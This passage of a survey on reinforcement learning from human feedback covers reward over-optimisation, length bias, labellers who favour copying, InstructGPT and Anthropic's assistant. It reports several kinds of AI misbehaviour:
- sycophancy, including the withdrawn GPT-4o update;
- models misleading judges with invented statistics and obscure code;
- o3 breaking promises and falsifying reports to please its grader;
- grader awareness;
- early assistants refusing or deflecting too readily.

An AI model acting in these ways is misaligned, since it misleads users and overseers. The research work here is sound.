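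predicted score × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the true score has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, responses with a predicted score of 3 have an average true score of 2. Noise therefore makes the gain smaller than predicted, and the researchers see its effect in α. But the true score would still rise with the predicted one, so noise alone can't explain why the true score eventually falls. They attribute the fall, and most of β, to distribution shift. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model scores length highly even where extra length no longer helps.

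Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models hardly did better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times gave a test loss of 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. A generator with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger generator did not over-optimise sooner.

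These results are strong evidence about the curve's shape, but weaker evidence about where it peaks for real labellers. The gold model's labels are always consistent, and its errors may resemble those of the smaller models, which have the same architecture. Most of the experiments also used a single kind of task.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

In the runs by Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty made the generator settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the training early would. At a given divergence, it raised the small model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments. They caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update was also already slowing the drift.

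This is compatible with the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty, since an unpenalised run can produce good text at one stage and worse text as training continues. The experimenter has to know when to stop, and can't tell from the predicted reward, which is still rising. Using a penalty requires the same knowledge, because the experimenter has to choose its strength.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how a penalty can fail. Suppose the reference model would give a certain nonsensical response with probability q, and the reward model mistakenly scores it s points above all the others, which are equal. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives this response more than half the time once

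s > β × ln(1/q)

approximately. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. For a response with a probability of one in a billion, the threshold is 0.05 × 20.7, or 1.04 points, which is not a large error for a reward model. A β ten times as strong would raise it to 10.4 points but would also hold back improvements that people want. If errors can grow faster than the logarithm of a text's rarity, no fixed β is safe. In practice, PPO learns only from the texts it samples, so it would probably never find a one-in-a-billion response unless less rare ones led towards it.

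Recent theory is mixed on whether constraints on the policy work. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kwa and colleagues (2024) and Fluri and colleagues (2025) showing that they can fail, and work by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) that gives a guarantee for one such constraint. Fluri and colleagues also show that a small average error in the reward model doesn't in general ensure a good policy. The errors can lie in texts that are rare before training, which keeps the average low, and optimisation may then make those texts common.

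### Combining several reward models

A larger reward model would help, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* points out that this isn't always feasible, because reward models usually start from language models that need extensive pretraining. The alternative is an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their starting weights or training data. Christiano and colleagues had already averaged the scores of three reward models. A more cautious rule is to use the lowest score, so that a strange text gains nothing if only one model overrates it.

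An ensemble can't remove errors that all its members share, and data from Stiennon and colleagues suggest that such errors are common. On summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, their two reward models agreed with labellers on 67.5% and 69.7% of pairs, while two labellers agreed on 70.8%. If all mistakes were independent and all pairs equally hard, these rates imply that the reward models would agree with each other on about 67% of pairs, but they agreed on 78.8%. Some pairs are easier than others, which may explain part of the difference, but the models had also learned from the same comparisons. Ensemble members that are also the same size could be even more alike.

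### Correcting one bias at a time

Researchers can correct directly for a known error, such as the preference for longer text. Lamparth and colleagues tested how such a correction affects the rest of a generator's behaviour. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and a published reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

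A stronger length penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the decline. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes.

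Lamparth and colleagues call this **reward bias substitution**. Careful answers often include qualifications, which take up space. Penalising length discourages these qualifications, and reward models already tend to favour confident text, which plausibly explains the rise in confidence. The large fall in accuracy might have another cause, such as shorter answers leaving the model less room to work out a fact. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that one led to the other.

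Length is also connected to flattery. The group examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Responses that took the person's side were on average 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although in the training experiment the researchers found no significant change in how often the model gave in to users.

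The usual tests can miss a failed correction because they use a fixed collection of responses. The group re-examined a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across all prompts, the method cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But after the correction, four leading reward models favoured shorter answers among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a generator chooses between. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favoured longer or shorter answers. With one reward model, using the corrected scores for best-of-N sampling lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 3.6 percentage points.

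They also prove that this blind spot is general by constructing four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, even when the test includes the true reward of every response. The cases differ only in the reference model, and no score calculated on the fixed test set could distinguish them. After optimisation, the correction succeeds in the first case. In the second, it succeeds but strengthens another bias. In the third, it shifts the problem to another bias without improving the text, and in the fourth, it makes the text worse without strengthening another bias.

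The group therefore recommends optimising against the corrected reward model, by best-of-N or a short training run, and measuring changes in the output, including at least length, confidence and flattery. It also recommends using at least two different reference models. None of the 30 published corrections the group surveyed came with all the evidence needed to confirm success. Twelve came with evidence of a real improvement after optimisation, but too few other features had been checked. The recommended test can detect only shifts towards features that testers have chosen to measure.

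### Collecting fresh comparisons

New labels on the generator's current output can expose errors that nobody had anticipated. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the experimenters cover a total distance d in k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one. Every round then adds (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)), and k rounds add up to

d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

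The gain over a single round is β × d × ln k. With the invented constants from before, one round to d = 7.4 gives a score of 0.89 and four rounds to the same distance would give 2.12.

The estimate is probably optimistic. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers didn't test either assumption. The formula must also break down when the rounds become very short. Since α stays the same, fresh labels would not change the loss from ordinary noise. The direct evidence is more modest and consists of both the win rates of 64% and 65% for online summaries and the Atari experiments in which continued labelling prevented lasting failures.

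Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that over repeated rounds, a generator and its evaluator can settle into shared blind spots as each adapts to the other. Fresh comparisons break this pattern only if labellers notice the errors, and a mistake they consistently reward will persist through any number of rounds.

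## When people's judgements reward the wrong text

New human judgements reveal over-optimisation because labellers' approval of the text falls. But if the labellers themselves choose badly, an accurate reward model learns to do the same. Training then raises both the predicted reward and the labellers' approval, so new judgements from them don't reveal the problem.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between what developers want from a text (such as a correct answer), the verdict of a person with limited time, and the automatic score used in training. Reward-model error is a gap between the automatic score and the person's verdict. When people reward the wrong text, the gap is between their verdict and what developers want, and detecting it requires evidence that does not come from the labellers.

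### Models that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem with summaries. Labellers compared summaries from the team's main models, each trained on 60,000 comparisons, with summaries from other sources. The table shows the share of 1,024 texts per dataset for which a majority of three labellers preferred the main model's summary.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
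|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model | 96% | 91% |
| A supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| A supervised model trained further on 60,000 comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

Such large wins over human writers would be astonishing for a model with 774 million parameters, and the researchers found them worrying. The same models lost to lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the source. Lead-3 beat the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

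The main models had also learned to copy. The next table shows OpenAI's figures for how many summary sentences came word for word from the source, along with the authors' own check of 30 summaries per model and dataset.

| Source of summaries | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
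| Main model (reward learning only) | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised model with reward learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 1% | 3% | no count | no count |

For an article about Solar Impulse 2, an experimental plane grounded in China, the main model copied two passages saying that bad weather had stopped the plane and that an overnight stop had stretched to two and a half weeks. Both are true, but the reference summary also says that the flight was meant to prove the power of renewable energy.

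The main models did not always copy from the start of the text. On news, 78% of summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% did so when the article opened with a preamble such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the share fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The pretrained model hardly ever copied preambles either, so it is unclear whether the reward model had learned anything more than to reward copying.

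### Safe copying or quick checking

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labellers to penalise false statements but did not tell them to penalise copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied a sentence, and because the result was accurate, training made copying more common. On this account, the labellers followed their instructions, which left out something the researchers wanted.

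This is a good explanation for the wins over the supervised models. Those models often changed the meaning when they paraphrased, by swapping names or merging sentences. A reader who cares most about accuracy should prefer the model that copies, even though the supervised model with reward learning had better ROUGE scores.

The other explanation is that labellers used copying as a shortcut. They can quickly see whether a sentence occurs in the source, while checking a paraphrase takes thought. OpenAI describes the suspected rule as "if the summary copies, then select it". The main evidence is that labellers strongly preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries. OpenAI considered the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message, so a concern for accuracy alone should not have produced such lopsided results.

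However, the shortcut is an inference from the results. The labels came without reasons, and the paper doesn't give an accuracy count for the references or establish how many labellers used the shortcut. It also can't be the only influence on their choices, because the news model copied nearly every sentence and still lost to lead-3 on 60% of articles. Labellers probably also cared which sentences a summary contained.

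Later evidence supports the shortcut explanation for Reddit but weakens it for news. The more carefully trained labellers of Stiennon and colleagues also preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries of news articles, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these ratings themselves. News articles usually begin with the main facts, so their opening sentences can make a good summary. On Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly with the trained labellers. Stiennon and colleagues had filtered their Reddit dataset for quality, so the comparison with the 2019 results is inexact, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that many of the 2019 labellers were not judging overall quality.

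Labels were typically due back within about 30 minutes, so Ziegler and colleagues did not detect the habit in time to penalise it. They often labelled samples themselves to see how a model was doing, but were uneasy about publishing their own judgements as results. The accuracy check is the only exception in the paper.

### Agreeing with the user

People who ask an assistant a question often have no source text to check the answer against, and they may be more willing to approve an answer that matches what they already believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use **sycophancy** for a model's pursuit of human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four situations:

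- **Feedback.** The assistants commented on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. Their comments were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.
- **Challenges.** After an answer, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India.
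- **Suggested answers.** A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.
- **Repeated mistakes.** Users attributed famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

These tests show that the behaviour was common, but they can't isolate its cause, since the developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback. So the group examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices with the others held constant. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many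 as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

Optimisation can magnify an effect of that size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of about 0.24. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(difference / β). With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, that factor is exp(4.8), or about 120. If the reference model agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time, the optimal policy would agree with them 97% of the time, provided nothing else in the score favoured correcting them.

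In practice, other features affect the score. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. In the same study, people and reward models usually preferred truthful responses to convincing sycophantic ones, but not always.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often right, since an assistant should agree with a valid claim. They count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation doesn't justify it. They used a language model to grade how strongly responses agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices. The choices were made by crowdworkers (HH-RLHF), users of a public website (Chatbot Arena) and annotators in five countries (Community Alignment).

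| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. The datasets differed most when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. For these claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The negative figure means that Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable responses.

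Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That is a fair conclusion about the labels, but it does not settle what happens after training, because optimisation can turn a weak preference in the labels into a strong tendency in the model. They also note that a model rewarded for many well-deserved agreements may learn to agree in general.

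The behaviour also has sources other than human labels. In tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without any further training.

### More convincing without being more correct

An outsider can often recognise flattery, but Wen and colleagues studied errors that are hard to see even for someone looking for them. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could measure correctness separately from approval.

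They started with supervised models of about 7 billion parameters and trained them with PPO. For the question task, they tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialised one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for that task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest available tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59 against 0.63).

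The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers within three minutes each and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes each. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
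| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. To make the comparison fair, the last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. With the specialised reward model, the judges were less accurate than a coin toss.

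Carelessness does not explain these results. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, and those judging answers used the full three minutes both times. The students judging programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people did not cause the increase. The general reward model had been trained on other people's choices, so it had not merely learned these judges' habits.

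The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model might start an argument by defending one answer and end it by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies harder to notice. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

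The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions. The students couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on their own three to five tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. The earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test.

As a control, the researchers trained models directly on correctness. Correctness improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, although the models were small and the time limits were short. The study did not test how more or less capable judges would do.

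### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

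OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 1 point higher on user ratings. With all the weight on the primary signal, the frank answer scores 0.5 points higher overall. If the primary signal gets 60% of the weight and user ratings get 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher overall, even though the scores on each signal haven't changed.

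OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The user trial was a poor check on what the model had learned from the new reward, because both depended on immediate approval. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this kind of evaluation in 2019.

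OpenAI's shorter note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI wrote both accounts, and neither includes an experiment that separates the effect of user ratings from that of the other changes. The longer one describes its findings as an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to be willing to block a release over concerns about behaviour, even when user trials go well.

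### Acting on what the grader rewards

A model can please its judges without representing them, because training has reinforced the text they liked. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

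They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The contrast matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that everyone else shared it.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

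| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, had similar results. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks. Conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional European law showed much less change, so the trend was specific to the grader.

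The graders were programs, so this isn't direct evidence about models trained on human approval. It also comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The invented documents may have changed the models in other ways too. Højmark and colleagues cite related signs in other systems. When Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

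In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe exploiting a judge's blind spots as a step beyond padding or flattery, because the model now treats the evaluator as separate from the task. This would make the problem harder to correct, because if labellers began to penalise flattery, such a model might avoid it only where it expected someone to check. Højmark and colleagues see preliminary support for this concern in earlier work, where training against deceptive behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

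### Improving the judgements

Careful labeller training has the clearest record of reducing shortcuts. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, who preferred the larger reward-trained model's summaries to the Reddit references about 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. This is far below the 96% reported in 2019 but much more believable. The labellers also gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the model's summaries, compared with 23% of the references. The researchers checked that the model was not merely copying more.

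However, training labellers to agree with researchers helps only with errors the researchers can see. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few samples can be misled just as their judges were.

Asking narrower questions addresses a different weakness. Ziegler and colleagues proposed having labellers describe a summary's faults, but did not test this. Sharma and colleagues tried something similar with a reward model, adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. When they used these scores to choose the best of many samples, the chosen responses were more truthful than those chosen with the ordinary scores. The reward model could therefore help identify truthful answers, but its ordinary scores did not make full use of that ability.

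A more specific criterion can also make things worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness or social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with instructions that played these values down. The group had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones had effects in both directions. Even a very narrow question does not help judges find a hidden error. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the judges only had to decide whether an output was correct.

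Such judges need help with checking. Extra time alone may not be enough, since the specialised reward model was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit. Better tests would help with programs, because each problem came with an average of 34 tests and the students wrote only a few of their own. For prose, an AI system can write a critique that points to a possible error, so the person has to check one claim instead of the whole text.

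A critique can itself be wrong, and studies of debate and other AI help have had mixed results. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such aids have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues did so for critiques in 2022.

How well a detector appears to work depends on which errors it is tested on, as Wen and colleagues found with an automatic method that uses a model's internal activity. An earlier version of the method had separated good from bad output almost perfectly (ROC-AUC 0.993) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On programs from the model trained for approval, the method did little better than guessing.

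## From summaries to general assistants

The summarisers of 2019 had mostly learned to copy, so they showed little about what reward learning could achieve with better labels. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues redesigned the labelling and ran a fairer test. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic extended the method from a single task to assistants that take almost any request.

### Summaries after the labels improved

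Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 Reddit posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Every text generator began as a supervised model trained to imitate those references. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter reward-trained model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, at about 65% after adjusting for length. The adjustment matters because reward training had made the summaries longer, and length accounted for about a third of this model's lead over its supervised counterpart. Some of the extra length was useful. When labellers rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately, the model improved on all four, most of all on coverage.

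In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. He has had a girlfriend before, but they never went on dates. The human-written summary misleadingly describes it as a first date "after 3 years in a relationship". The reward-trained model's summary includes the first ever date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. The researchers picked this post because it is short, so this example doesn't measure how much the summaries differ in general.

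The reward-trained models also worked on news articles, although neither their comparisons nor their reference summaries included any news. On a seven-point scale, the larger model scored almost as well as a model of similar size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long in tokens. It had therefore learned something about summaries in general from the comparisons. However, the news-trained model was not a very strong baseline, because it had learned to imitate reference summaries that labellers liked less than the first three sentences of the article.

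These gains were expensive. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for most of a year. The labels took thousands of hours of paid work (about 3,200 if each of the 64,832 comparisons took three minutes), plus much of the researchers' own time. The group could not afford to collect a similar number of carefully written summaries, so the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had posted. Some of the advantage over these models may come from more careful human input rather than from the use of comparisons.

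### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT, the model they trained from it, wrote the story.

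Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions in OpenAI's web interface. Almost half asked for a piece of writing, and only 4% asked for a summary. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had hired after a screening test, supplied the human input. The training had three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
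2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the generator against the reward model on 31,000 customer prompts.

A ranking of K responses contains K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The full set therefore held between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking in the same update, which also meant scoring each response only once.

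The table shows how often labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other models of the same size. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks with instructions, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with helpful examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after the first stage only | 73% |
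| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% |

Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model beat the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The third row is the most useful for judging reward learning, because it separates the effect of the rankings from that of the written examples. However, the rankings covered more prompts and the last stage used far more computing, so the comparison is not between equal resources.

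The researchers also checked whether the model had only learned the tastes of its own labellers. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. Reward models trained on comparisons from four fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose data they were trained on. However, both groups came from the same suppliers, and over 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the result as alignment to a particular group of people rather than to human values in general.

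### Truthfulness, harm and losses elsewhere

In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true, are less clear. The paper's introduction says InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, while its results section calls the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

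InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When instructed to produce toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

The labels help explain this pattern. The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request might be harmful, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The model therefore learned to follow instructions whether or not they were good.

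Some of InstructGPT's simpler mistakes may have a similar origin. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed several factors. The researchers suspect that they caused such hedging by telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

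Training with PPO also made the model worse at reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an **alignment tax**. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by adding a term to the objective that rewards the generator for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. With this term, the model outperformed GPT-3 on the commonsense test, though it still did worse on reading comprehension and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the lost abilities. One plausible reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the customers' prompts, which contain little translation.

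The supervised and reinforcement learning stages together used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining, not counting experiments or the labellers' work.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose one to continue from. In the helpfulness task, the worker asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, the worker tried to provoke harmful responses, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful one. The reward model then learned to score that response lower.

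The project collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, which were the source of the public HH-RLHF dataset. Bai and colleagues selected workers by the quality of their writing instead of their agreement with the researchers, hoping that variety would make up for less checking. Researchers and workers agreed about 63% of the time, well below the 77% in the summarisation project. The method still produced a useful assistant. Crowdworkers preferred its responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. The group cautions that this test was not adversarial and may not represent real use.

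Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising the less harmful response, and the reverse was also true. Early generators were too cautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A flat refusal earns a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn, while a helpful answer is much harder to learn. The red-teaming task made this worse because workers always steered towards the more harmful response, so the later turns contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The group partly corrected the imbalance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommended asking workers to choose the best response in future.

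The project also provides better evidence than the 2019 experiments did that collecting fresh comparisons helps. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and the generators roughly every week and deployed the new generators to workers. They then did two training runs with identical settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the start of the project, and the other used an even mix from three stages. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mix. Later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model was right on 74% of the pairs from the first stage and 67% of those from the last.

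On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, training hurt small models but helped the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no worked examples. Trivia questions were the exception. At OpenAI, by contrast, even a much larger model got worse at some tasks. The two groups used different tests and training procedures, so we can't attribute the difference to model size alone.

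Honesty improved less convincingly. Large models did better on TruthfulQA after training, but the workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that did not work. In one test, the reward model strongly favoured a confident account of US presidential elections over an admission of ignorance, although the account gave the wrong number of electors. Researchers wrote this example by hand, so it differed from the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest.

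### Labels from AI systems, automatic checks and rubrics

Developers now have several ways to obtain a reward with fewer human comparisons, and the table lists what each requires. Direct preference optimisation is not one of these methods, since it still learns from comparisons.

| Source of the reward | How it works | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from AI systems | A language model chooses between responses | Principles for the choice, and checks against human judgement |
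| Checkable rewards | A program compares an answer with a known solution or runs the code | Problems, correct answers and tests |
| Rubrics | A language model marks a response on listed criteria | The criteria and their weights, or comparisons from which to derive them |

Using **labels from AI systems** changes the training loop the least, because a language model answers the comparison question and the rest can stay the same. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the purpose is to get around the limited supply of human annotation. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which uses written principles to guide the AI system's feedback. People were still involved in the process, and the paper's list of contributions includes work on collecting human feedback.

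**Checkable rewards** suit mathematics and programming. If a problem's answer is 408, a program can give a reward of 1 to any response that ends in 408 and 0 to the rest, so no labeller or reward model is needed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* credits DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Math with showing that large-scale training of this kind can produce strong reasoning models. Tülu 3, a published training recipe, includes training on such tasks alongside other methods.

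Developers still have to decide what the check should cover. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or a suitable length, and that an answer key doesn't determine how much each should count. A weak check can also fail in the same way as a hurried labeller. For example, one model learned to write tangled programs that passed two easy tests. Some developers use a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, either in addition to the final answer or instead of it.

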